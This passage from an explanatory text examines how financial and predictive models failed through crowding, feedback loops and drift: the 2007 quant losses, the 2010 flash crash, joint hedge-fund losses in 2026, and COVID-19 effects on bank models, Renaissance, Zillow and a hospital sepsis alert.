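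The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen modelled this kind of loop and named it a liquidity spiral. A much simplified version needs only three quantities:

- L is the leverage that lenders allow, with every fund already at its limit.
- X is the total of the positions that similar funds hold, in millions of dollars.
- λ is the fraction by which closing $1 million of those positions moves prices against the remaining holders.

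If the funds together lose $1 million, they must close L million dollars of positions to get back to the limit. Closing them moves prices by λL, which costs the group a further λLX million. That loss forces another round of sales, and so on. For each dollar of the original loss, the total comes to

1 + λLX + (λLX)² + (λLX)³ + … = 1/(1 − λLX)

as long as λLX is less than 1. Suppose similar funds hold $10 billion of positions and closing $1 million of them moves prices by a thousandth of one percent. At a leverage of 4 to 1, λLX is 0.4 and each dollar of initial loss becomes $1.67. At 8 to 1, λLX is 0.8 and each dollar becomes $5. Doubling the leverage has tripled the damage. If the funds' positions then grow by another quarter, λLX reaches 1, and the losses continue until buyers arrive from outside or the funds have little left to sell. (The formula keeps λ and X fixed, so it is only a rough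 guide once the funds have sold much of what they hold.)

Brunnermeier and Pedersen add a second loop, in which L changes too. A lender often cannot tell whether a price has fallen because of bad news or because somebody had to sell, so when prices swing more, it demands more collateral per dollar of positions. If the limit L drops from 8 to 6, the fund with $25 million must close $50 million of positions even if it has lost nothing.

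Khandani and Lo note in a later paper that Brunnermeier used such spirals to explain how American mortgage losses could set off a much wider credit crisis. The expected mortgage losses were about as large as the losses from a 2–3% fall in the US stock market, which is not rare.

A manager in 2007 knew very little about X. Even an estimate of λ from past trades was less certain than it looked, because those trades were mostly made when other funds were not trying to sell the same assets.

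### Twenty-five standard deviations

Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank saw "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" that week. If daily results followed a bell curve with the standard deviation in the bank's models, a loss that large would occur about once in 3 × 10¹³⁷ days. The universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old, and even a loss of eight standard deviations would be expected only once in roughly 300 times that long.

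Bad luck is therefore not a serious explanation, even for someone who had good reason to trust the model. Suppose a manager had put the chance that the model was badly wrong at one in a million, and that, if it was wrong, days like these would occur once in 10,000. After a single such day, the odds that the model was wrong would be more than 10¹²⁰ to 1.

Viniar's figure was the ratio of an actual loss to an estimated standard deviation. The loss was real, so the estimate or the assumption of a bell curve must have been wrong. Khandani and Lo make the same point when they call it disingenuous to say that a strategy works except during such events. In their view, either extreme results are far more common than a bell curve allows, or the standard deviation varies and occasionally jumps.

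A rise in correlation can produce such a jump. In the first section's example of a fund with a hundred bets, a manager who assumed a correlation of zero when it was really 0.5 would underestimate the standard deviation about sevenfold. A loss of 3.5 true standard deviations would then look like a loss of 25. The example doesn't describe Goldman's portfolio. Khandani and Lo's rule lost 5.5 of its own standard deviations on its worst day in August 2007, so Goldman's funds must have lost more than the rule, or had lower estimates of their risk, or both.

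Better statistics on the same data would have had limited benefit because, as in 1998, the data contained almost no examples of everyone selling at once. Matthew Rothman, a quantitative strategy analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, concluded soon afterwards that the risk models had not accounted for quantitative managers becoming a distinct asset class with its own contagion.

By the definition used so far, the signals probably did not go through a regime change. The rule's cumulative profits fell sharply in the second week of August and then kept rising roughly as before, so the relation between yesterday's returns and today's had not changed permanently. The lasting change was in the number of funds with similar positions and in how much they had borrowed. That change had been under way for years, and a backtest on stock prices would have shown it only as a slow decline in profit,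 which managers responded to by borrowing more.

### What the individual trades revealed

In 2008 Khandani and Lo went back to the episode with a record of about 805 million trades, made from July to September 2007 in the stocks of the S&P 1500, a broad index of US companies. This time they also simulated five portfolios of a kind that quantitative funds used. Three bought stocks that were cheap relative to the company's book value, earnings or cash flow, and shorted expensive ones. The other two bought stocks whose prices or earnings had been rising strongly and shorted the weakest.

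The three cheap-stock portfolios began losing money at the start of July, a month before anyone talked of a crisis. This alone proves little, because cheap stocks sometimes do badly for ordinary reasons, so Khandani and Lo also looked at trading volume. A fund that closes one of these portfolios trades the cheapest and most expensive stocks in a ranking and leaves the middle alone. For each day, Khandani and Lo calculated what share of the variation in trading volume between stocks they could explain by how extreme each stock's rankings were. The share had stayed at or below 5% all year until late July, when it began to climb. It passed 10% in early August, which showed that trading was unusually heavy in the stocks that such portfolios contain.

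To time the selling within the day, they ran a faster version of the original rule. Every five minutes it bought the tenth of stocks that had just fallen most and shorted the tenth that had just risen most. These results and those from the five portfolios suggested two bursts of selling. The first lasted from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on Wednesday 1 August. The second ran from the market open on Monday 6 August until around 1 p.m. In the daily simulation, Monday had been mildly profitable and the trouble had seemed to start on Tuesday.

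A change among buyers may also have contributed to the losses on Wednesday 8 August. The five-minute rule had earned about 0.05% on an average trade over the first three days of the month, but on 8 August it lost 0.19%. It lost in every group of stocks that Khandani and Lo tried, whether they sorted companies by size, industry or the five measures. Yet the signs of portfolio selling in the volume data, with one exception, were not much stronger than on Monday or Tuesday, which suggests that the sellers had not changed much.

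Khandani and Lo conjecture that short-term traders who normally buy from hurried sellers and resell a little later withdrew that day. By 2007 many of these traders were hedge funds, which, unlike the exchanges' official dealers, had no duty to keep trading. These funds had probably lost money on Monday and Tuesday, and may have realized that more selling was coming than they could absorb. In the formula above, λ rose just when the forced sales were largest.

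Trading had been getting harder for weeks. Khandani and Lo estimate that the price impact of a trade rose by half between 2 July and 26 July, a large increase for a market that had grown steadily easier to trade in over the previous five years. They assume that price impact grows with the logarithm of a trade's size, so very large trades move prices only a little more than small ones. Under that assumption, a $5,000 purchase on 26 July moved a stock's price as much as a $353,000 purchase had on 2 July.

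Anyone able to keep buying made large gains. The positions that the daily rule would have chosen from the returns of 8 August earned 8.2% over the following five days, with no extra leverage, and those from 9 August earned 9.0%. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five simulated portfolios were within 2% of their values on the morning of 8 August.

### Who sold first

Nobody outside the firms involved has identified the first seller. Khandani and Lo's preferred explanation is that a firm with several strategies lost money on mortgages and sold its stocks because they were the easiest thing to sell. The timing fits, since July had been a terrible month for credit investments and firms take several business days after the end of a month to value their portfolios. But they accept that the data are equally consistent with several quantitative managers deciding at the beginning of August to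 borrow less as a precaution, without knowing how many others held the same stocks.

Which explanation is right matters for preventing a repeat. Tighter control of lending might have stopped a forced sale, but in the second explanation the trigger was a few managers being careful.

All the evidence on this point is indirect, drawn from simulated portfolios and public prices, and Khandani and Lo ask readers to be sceptical of their conclusions. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew the answer. They took this back a year later because they had come to think that even those directly involved may not have understood what was happening around them. Goldman's asset management arm found signs of the same selling in Japan, Britain and continental Europe, which suggests a seller with international portfolios, or more than one seller.

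The evidence is stronger for the rest of the hypothesis than for the identity of the seller. The losses without news, the heavy trading at the ends of the rankings and the quick recovery all fit a chain of sales among similar funds, and it is hard to think of another explanation for all three.

### The joint losses of 2026

Hedge funds of different types again lost money together in 2026, and this time some data on their actual trades reached the press. Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, tells clients what those funds are collectively buying, selling and earning. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), a trade-press article, relays Goldman's figures from Reuters for three groups: funds whose managers pick stocks by studying companies, funds that pick them by model, and funds that combine many strategies. All three groups lost more than 0.8%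 on each of 4 February, 28 July and 15 October 2026, which had not happened on any day between the COVID-19 crisis and the end of 2025.

The October losses centred on companies that benefit from spending on AI, such as chip makers and data-centre operators. A high US inflation figure had revived expectations of further interest-rate rises. On each trading day from 8 to 14 October, hedge funds were net sellers of a basket of about 100 AI-related stocks, reversing their net buying since early 2025. The stock-pickers lost money every day of the week to 15 October.

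On 26 October, Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens* reported further losses, the steepest in a day since the pandemic, so the count of three joint losses may already have been out of date. Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026) reported that trend-following funds, which buy whatever has been rising and sell whatever has been falling, had just had their worst week in two years. Hedge funds worldwide lost more than 3% in the week ending 20 November, their worst week since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*.

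These losses are much smaller than those of 2007. A fund leveraged 8 to 1 in Khandani and Lo's simulation lost 11% on each of two consecutive days, while the threshold for a joint loss in 2026 was 0.8%. The stock-pickers were still up 14.3% for the year in mid-October.

In 2026, funds lost money and then cut their risk, which is part of the forced-selling loop. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reports that sharp losses in both human-run and model-driven strategies triggered widespread cuts. The cuts may also have been badly timed again. According to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds return to buying US equities after month-long selloff*, funds went back to buying US stocks only in late November, after about a month of selling, in a week when the market was already rebounding strongly. How much this cost them is unclear, because the positions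 they had closed may not have moved with the overall market.

The evidence from October 2026 doesn't show that some funds' selling caused other funds' losses. In August 2007 the losing portfolios were market-neutral and the market was quiet, so other funds' selling was the most likely cause. In October 2026 there was bad news about stocks that many funds owned. Bruno Schneller of the investment firm Erlen Capital Management told Reuters that the sell-off exposed how much of the industry was trading the same theme under different labels. Funds with the same holdings would have lost money together even if none of them had sold, which would be enough to explain the joint losses without a spiral of selling.

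Heavy selling by hedge funds probably pushed prices down further, as it usually does. But Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn* reported in late November that longer-term investors were still putting money into stocks while hedge funds reduced their holdings. Buyers like these, who have no lenders to worry about, weaken a spiral. The existence of a spiral in 2026 is therefore an inference. Testing it would take a comparison like MacKenzie's for 1998, between the AI stocks that hedge funds owned heavily and similar stocks that they did not.

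## Algorithms reacting to one another: the flash crash of May 2010

The selling of August 2007 took days, which gave fund managers time to decide whether to join in. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, too fast for people to do much except switch systems off. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the Dow Jones share index dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes. Automated systems with different owners and purposes reacted to one another, and some of those reactions made matters worse for everyone. Lenders and margin calls played little part.

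The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures, investigated the crash together. Their staffs published preliminary findings within two weeks and a final joint report that September, both collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The most detailed academic study is *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), which uses confidential records of every trade in the main futures market, including the account on each side.

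### From 2:32 to 3:08

Investors were nervous before the crash because of bad news about government debt in Europe, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, which lets investors gain or lose with the S&P 500 index without trading the 500 shares. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000. By 2:30 the buy orders waiting in that market had fallen to less than half their early-morning value.

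| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders begin selling contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 net |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
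| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| Until 3:00 | Some individual shares trade at absurd prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the drop |

### A program with one rule

The press named the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The company wanted protection against further falls in the shares it owned, and selling futures is a quick way to get it. But selling $4.1 billion of contracts at once would drive the price down before the sale was finished, so large investors give such orders to an execution algorithm, a program that splits them into small pieces. This one was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

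Tying sales to volume makes sense on most days, because a sale usually moves the price less when many other people are trading. But under this rule, the algorithm's selling speed depends entirely on volume. According to slides from an early presentation by Kirilenko and colleagues, the market traded an average of about 37,000 contracts a minute while the price was falling on 6 May, compared with about 4,600 during the same minutes of the three previous afternoons. The algorithm would have needed about three hours to finish at the earlier rate, but on 6 May it took about 20 minutes.

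The company had made a sale of this size once in the previous year. That time it used both manual trading and algorithms based on price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

### How resales became permission to sell more

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds for a small profit on each trade. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which had handled about a third of all E-mini trading earlier in the week. These traders keep very little of what they buy, and the 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days studied. Slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, never held more than 1,500. Both groups could resell 75,000 contracts to other traders, but they would not hold that many themselves.

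By about 2:41 the fast traders had accumulated roughly 3,300 contracts and started to sell. Few other buyers were left, so they sold mostly to one another. Each resale added to the market's volume, and the algorithm's rule allowed it to sell 9% of that volume too.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that all other trading stays at 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands h times within the minute. Then

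algorithm's sales this minute = 0.09 × last minute's volume

this minute's volume = 20,000 + h × algorithm's sales this minute

Starting from a minute with a volume of 20,000, the first three minutes look like this:

| Minute | Algorithm's sales, h = 5 | Volume, h = 5 | Algorithm's sales, h = 10 | Volume, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 29,000 | 1,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 2,610 | 33,050 | 3,420 | 54,200 |
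| 3 | 2,975 | 34,873 | 4,878 | 68,780 |

With five trades per contract, the algorithm's sales rise by almost two-thirds in two minutes, although no new buyers have arrived who want to keep the contracts. Volume levels off at about 36,000 a minute. With ten trades per contract, it would level off only at 200,000, and above about eleven (1 divided by 0.09), it would grow without limit until the order was complete. The loop resembles the spiral of forced sales in 2007, except that trading volume drives it instead of losses.

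In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200, or one for every 135 contracts traded. Because the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of trading volume, their trading alone could have led it to sell up to 2,400 more contracts.

Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, called this "hot potato volume". He had told senators in May that volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times higher, even as the gap between buying and selling prices widened (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). The seller needed liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much, and the algorithm used volume as a stand-in for it.

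### The five-second pause

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The algorithm alone would have filled them in under half a minute at its average pace up to then.

CME Group's exchange had an automatic safeguard, called Stop Logic, against chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent that afternoon, Stop Logic halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and the market then reopened with an auction.

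After the pause the price stopped falling, and large buyers soon began to push it up. In a statement on the joint report, CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter the orders the market needed. The timing makes this plausible, but a single event can't show what would have happened otherwise. Prices were already very low, and some buyers may have been about to act anyway. In their slides, Kirilenko and colleagues listed how the pause worked as an open question. The selling algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after trading resumed, so the pause didn't work by stopping it.

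### Many safety checks at once

The pause applied only to the E-mini. By then the fall had spread to the stock market, partly through arbitrageurs, traders who bought the cheap futures while selling the matching shares or a fund that tracks the index. Their trades helped absorb the selling pressure on the E-mini by moving it to the stock market.

As share prices plunged, many trading firms' systems paused automatically. Firms build in these pauses because a violent price move may mean the data are wrong or losses are about to exceed a limit. Staff then had to decide whether to restart the systems without knowing whether the prices were real, or whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firm holding one half of a hedged position. According to the joint report, some firms resumed trading with smaller orders or less generous prices, and a significant number withdrew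 completely.

One firm can usually pause without harming the market, because its competitors keep trading. But these firms' checks all responded to the same price moves, so the firms paused together. This was a form of crowding, in which many independent actors follow rules that lead to the same action. Khandani and Lo suspect that short-term traders similarly stopped buying on 8 August 2007, but in 2010 much of the withdrawal was automatic.

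Sell orders kept arriving as falling prices triggered stop orders that many small investors had left with their brokers. The firms that normally fill such orders themselves instead began sending them to the exchanges, where the only remaining bids were sometimes stub quotes. These are placeholder prices, as low as one cent or as high as $100,000, that market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote. Nobody expected to trade at them, but the exchanges' computers treated them as valid.

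Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price got nothing back. At the Senate hearing, Senator Jim Bunning called the cancellations arbitrary and objected that they rescued people who had chosen to sell at any price.

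The exchange's pause stopped everyone in the E-mini at once and let new orders collect. The firms' checks removed the traders who normally stand ready to deal, while everyone else's orders kept coming. (Regulators later changed the rules on both trading pauses and stub quotes.)

### The dispute over the cause

According to the joint report, one large sale in an already fragile market set off the crash. The seller replied that it was only one of about 250 firms trading E-minis at the time, and that the market normally absorbs sales of that size easily.

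CME Group also objected, noting that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and that more than half of them were sold while the market was rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5% of all sales. None of these figures is in dispute, though CME has an interest in defending its own market.

They are less damaging to the official account than they look. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell less than 9% of current volume when volume is growing quickly. If volume doubles in a minute, the program's share is only 4.5%. And if much of the volume is the same contracts being traded back and forth, even a small share of it can be hard for the market to absorb. Comparing each group's net purchases or sales is more useful. The table uses the figures in the slides, where large buyers and sellers are accounts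 whose positions changed substantially over the whole day.

| Group | Net contracts bought, 2:32:00 to 2:45:28 | Net contracts bought, 2:45:33 to 3:08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Large sellers | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Large buyers | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Opportunistic traders, including arbitrageurs | +31,446 | +3,909 |
| Market makers | +1,205 | −1,566 |
| Fast traders | +1,368 | −2,477 |

During the fall, the large sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than the large buyers bought. The algorithm sold about 35,000 in those minutes, which was only 7% of the volume but about equal to the entire gap. This supports the official account up to a point, but other large sellers sold the remaining 49,000 or so, and the gap would also have closed if they had sold 35,000 fewer. In the recovery, the large sellers sold even more, but there were enough buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues asked in their slides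 why those buyers took so long, but had no answer.

Eric Hunsader, who runs the market-data firm Nanex, instead blamed a trader who he told Euromoney had bought 3,000 of the selling company's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of buy orders and flooding the data systems with price changes. Nanex also argued that the selling algorithm never sold into existing buy orders and only posted offers for others to accept, which would have put much less pressure on prices. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that partly contradicts this. It found that half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

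People also suspected the fast traders. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three days before the crash, then tested whether the relationship changed during the fall on 6 May. They found no significant change overall for the 16 fast accounts, but they did find one for the market makers, about half of whom withdrew during the recovery.

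The fast traders could still do harm while trading as usual. They tend to buy just before the price rises and sell just before it falls. On the earlier days, they made 34% of all purchases that took an existing sell offer, but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts before the price moved up. Such purchases remove offers just as they are running out. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts by taking existing buy offers while the price fell further. In a 2011 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded. In the published abstract, they report only that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change. Both can be true, because the same pattern may do much more damage when there are few offers in the market.

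The paper is not an independent check on the official account. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

### Navinder Sarao's false orders

In April 2015 the authorities arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao, whom the joint report had not mentioned, had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash.

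Sarao was spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would see supply or demand that did not exist. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), one of the programs typically placed five large sell orders at different prices, at least two price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program shifted all of them within about half a second, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. Other traders saw so many contracts apparently for sale that they lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy for less.

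On 6 May the program ran about 14 times, and its orders averaged over 20% of the sell side of the market. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, the day's net profit was $879,018 and the main cycle of false orders ran from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. These are apparently Chicago times, an hour behind New York, so the orders disappeared about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point.

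Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), he also admitted successfully manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. This was not an admission that he caused the crash. Sarao ran the same program about 3,650 times over several years, including on each of the two days before the crash, without any comparable collapse. The false orders may well have weakened the market beforehand by discouraging buyers, but they can't be the whole explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the trades "may have contributed". The judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, after he helped the government identify other market cheats.

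### Whether any component malfunctioned

Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, told the Senate hearing that investigators had found no evidence of a mistyped order or of hacking, though it was too early to rule these out. The final report did not blame either. The selling algorithm sold at the rate its users had chosen, and the fast traders' programs kept their holdings small. Sarao's program also worked as intended, as did the firms' safety checks, which stopped trading when prices moved too far, and the exchange's pause.

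So every component worked as designed, but some of the designs were bad. The selling algorithm should have had a limit on price or speed, and the company's earlier sale shows that it knew how to set one. Stub quotes were bound to cause trouble whenever no other quotes were left. These faults had done little harm before because they mattered only in unusual conditions, which other automated systems helped to create on 6 May.

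Coupling is the channel through which one actor's action changes the conditions another faces. In 1998 and 2007 the main channel was the price. The 2010 crash had at least two more: the volume figures that the selling algorithm used, and the list of waiting orders, which Sarao filled with false ones.

The crash was closer to what Ang and Timmermann call a jump than to a regime change, since the market had nearly returned to its starting level by 3:08. For those few minutes, volume was no longer a reliable measure of how much selling the market could absorb, and the algorithm's own selling helped cause this. A backtest on recorded trades would have missed the problem, because recorded volume doesn't change when the algorithm sells.

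## Training data that no longer described the world: COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic made the data behind many models misleading for months, whereas the figure that the selling algorithm relied on in May 2010 was misleading for a few minutes. During the pandemic, nobody knew whether the old data would ever be a good guide again. Models failed at lenders, hospitals and a home-buying company as well as at trading firms, and most of these failures would have happened even if no one else had used a similar model.

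Modellers call the problem drift. It is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that makes the model less accurate.

### What a clean payment record means

Suppose a lender with 1,000 borrowers predicts defaults over the next year based only on whether each borrower has recently missed a payment. In the past, 2% of borrowers with a clean record defaulted, and 20% of those with a missed payment did. In a normal year, 100 borrowers have missed a payment, so the model predicts 20 defaults among them and 18 among the other 900, for a total of 38.

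In a recession, 300 borrowers miss a payment. This change in the inputs is called data drift. The model now predicts 74 defaults, and if the two default rates still hold, its prediction is correct, even though the lender has never had such a bad year. Data drift does more harm when inputs fall outside the range in the training data. If the model also used the unemployment rate and was trained only on rates between 4% and 8%, its prediction at 15% would be little more than a guess.

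Now suppose the lender offers payment holidays, and all 300 struggling borrowers take one. The lender doesn't record postponed payments as missed, so every borrower has a clean record. This is concept drift, a change in what the same inputs mean.

| | Borrowers with a missed payment | Defaults the model predicts | Defaults if the borrowers' difficulties persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 38 | 38 |
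| Recession | 300 | 74 | 74 |
| Recession with payment holidays | 0 | 20 | 74 |

Someone monitoring only the inputs would see missed payments disappear, which looks like an improvement. Monitoring defaults doesn't help much either, because borrowers can't default on payments that aren't due. Some borrowers will find new jobs before their payment holiday ends, so the true number probably lies between 20 and 74, and the lender has no data to narrow that range.

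In symbols, with x for the inputs and y for the outcome,

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of a model's inputs, and concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Forbes and Rigobon made much the same distinction for stock markets when they asked whether the shocks had grown or the link between markets had changed.

### What British banks reported

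In August 2020, about five months after the first British lockdown began, the Bank of England surveyed banks about the pandemic's effect on their use of machine learning. Around 35% said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020). Bholat and colleagues think the likely causes were rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models.

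The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021) used a sample of only 26 banks, so 35% is about nine of them, but the sample's British banks and foreign banks operating in the UK together held around 88% of UK bank assets. The banks assessed themselves and reported only whether the effect was small or large. Many payment holidays were still running in August, so some of the banks that reported no harm may not have been able to see it yet.

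The government made the models unnecessary for one large group of loans, the "Bounce Back" loans to small businesses, by guaranteeing them in full. Lenders made these loans without assessing whether the borrower could repay. This got money out quickly by moving the risk to the taxpayer. Banks later used machine learning to look for riskier loans in their portfolios.

### Renaissance's two kinds of fund

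Renaissance Technologies is among the most successful quantitative firms in history. Its Medallion fund, which has taken no outside money since 1993, gained 76% in 2020. Its three funds for outside investors lost 19%, 32% and 31% that year, according to client letters reported by BNN Bloomberg.

The outside funds relied on estimates of beta, the percentage by which a portfolio tends to move when the market moves 1%. A fund uses beta to decide how much of the market to sell short as a hedge. Suppose it owns $100 million of stocks and estimates their beta at 0.8, so it shorts $80 million of the market. If beta turns out to be 1.2 in a crash and the market falls 20%, the stocks lose $24 million, the hedge gains $16 million, and the fund is down $8 million. The model's estimate then rises to 1.2, and the fund shorts $120 million against a new $100 million stock portfolio. If the market rises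 20% with beta back at 0.8, the fund loses another $8 million.

Something similar happened to Renaissance. In a September 2020 letter seen by BNN Bloomberg (2020), the firm told clients that its funds were under-hedged during the March collapse and then over-hedged from April to June, because its models had "overcompensated" for the original trouble.

By April, according to Institutional Investor, Renaissance had acknowledged in a document for one of its funds that the beta models "have not performed as expected", and it was telling clients that it was working on better ones. But knowing that an estimate had failed did not give Renaissance the right one, and the over-hedging continued until June.

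In December the firm instead told clients that its model implied results this bad were "not shocking" in such a long track record, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Exit After Firm's Anemic Run of Results* (2021). That would make 2020 bad luck rather than a changed regime. This explanation is hard to rule out, but Renaissance was writing to clients who were withdrawing their money. The fund that had lost 19% lost a further 9.5% in January.

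Medallion's success may have come from its speed. A Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that the outside fund with the 19% loss held its positions for six months to a year. The investor saw nothing wrong with that fund's models, saying "it's just the world is wrong." Managers who hold positions for a year find out once a year whether a forecast was right, while those who hold for a day find out about 250 times. But Medallion's two better years were reportedly 2000 and 2008, which were also turbulent. Fast trading may pay best when other people are in a hurry to trade, as it did for anyone still buying in August 2007, in which case Medallion's models did not need to learn anything new. Renaissance publishes too little to show which explanation is right.

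### Zillow's house prices

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes. It made owners cash offers, renovated the houses and tried to resell them within months. Zillow Group (2021) said on an earnings call that the plan depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The company had tested this on historical data and aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the homes it sold.

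The pandemic first froze the housing market and then drove prices up at an unprecedented rate. Zillow made 5.76% on its homes in the second quarter of 2021 but expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth quarter.

The profit was nearly three times the company's own limit, which suggests that its forecasts were already badly off, though in the company's favor. Zillow then bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). A company can't be certain that it mispriced a house until the house sells, so one that is growing quickly can own thousands of overpriced homes before it has booked many losses.

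Sellers made matters worse because they could turn down low offers. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. If half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, the forecasts are right on average. But if owners mostly accept the high offers, the company overpays by nearly 5% on the homes it buys.

Zillow paused new purchases in mid-October 2021, blaming a backlog of renovations. On 31 October, analysts at KeyBanc reported that many of Zillow's homes were on sale for less than it had paid. On 2 November, about four months after the profitable quarter ended, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected $240–265 million of further losses.

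Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, considered blaming the pandemic, adjusting the models and carrying on, but he thought it naive to assume that such disruptions would not recur. Zillow switched to helping owners sell their houses without buying the houses first, a business that didn't need the model.

Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account. They alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%. They also alleged that the company cut contractors' pay, so renovations slowed and unsold houses piled up. A court order that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the Supreme Court summarizes these allegations without ruling on them. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to settle the case for $212.5 million, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

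If managers really added close to 7% to most offers, that alone could account for a loss of 5–7%, even if the forecasts were good. But it would not explain the unexpected profit in the second quarter. The forecasts therefore probably did fail, but Zillow is a less clear example of drift than its own account suggests.

### A sepsis alarm at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis within six hours on a scale of 0 to 100, and the hospital alerted nurses at a score of 6. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned the alerts off.

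Nurses were the first to notice the rise in sepsis alerts. They said the levels felt untenable, according to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital already had a committee that oversaw such models and could stop one. Once the alerts stopped, staff had to recognize sepsis without them.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the model's alerts at Michigan and elsewhere.

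| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed their healthiest patients and explains part of the increase. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest of the increase must come from the new patients.

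*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alarms to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever in hospital often pointed to a bacterial infection in 2019, but in April 2020 it often pointed to the virus. This change is an example of concept drift, as with the clean payment records. One co-author chaired the committee that switched the model off, so the team knew the case well but was also defending its own decision. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct, and some may have been, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill.

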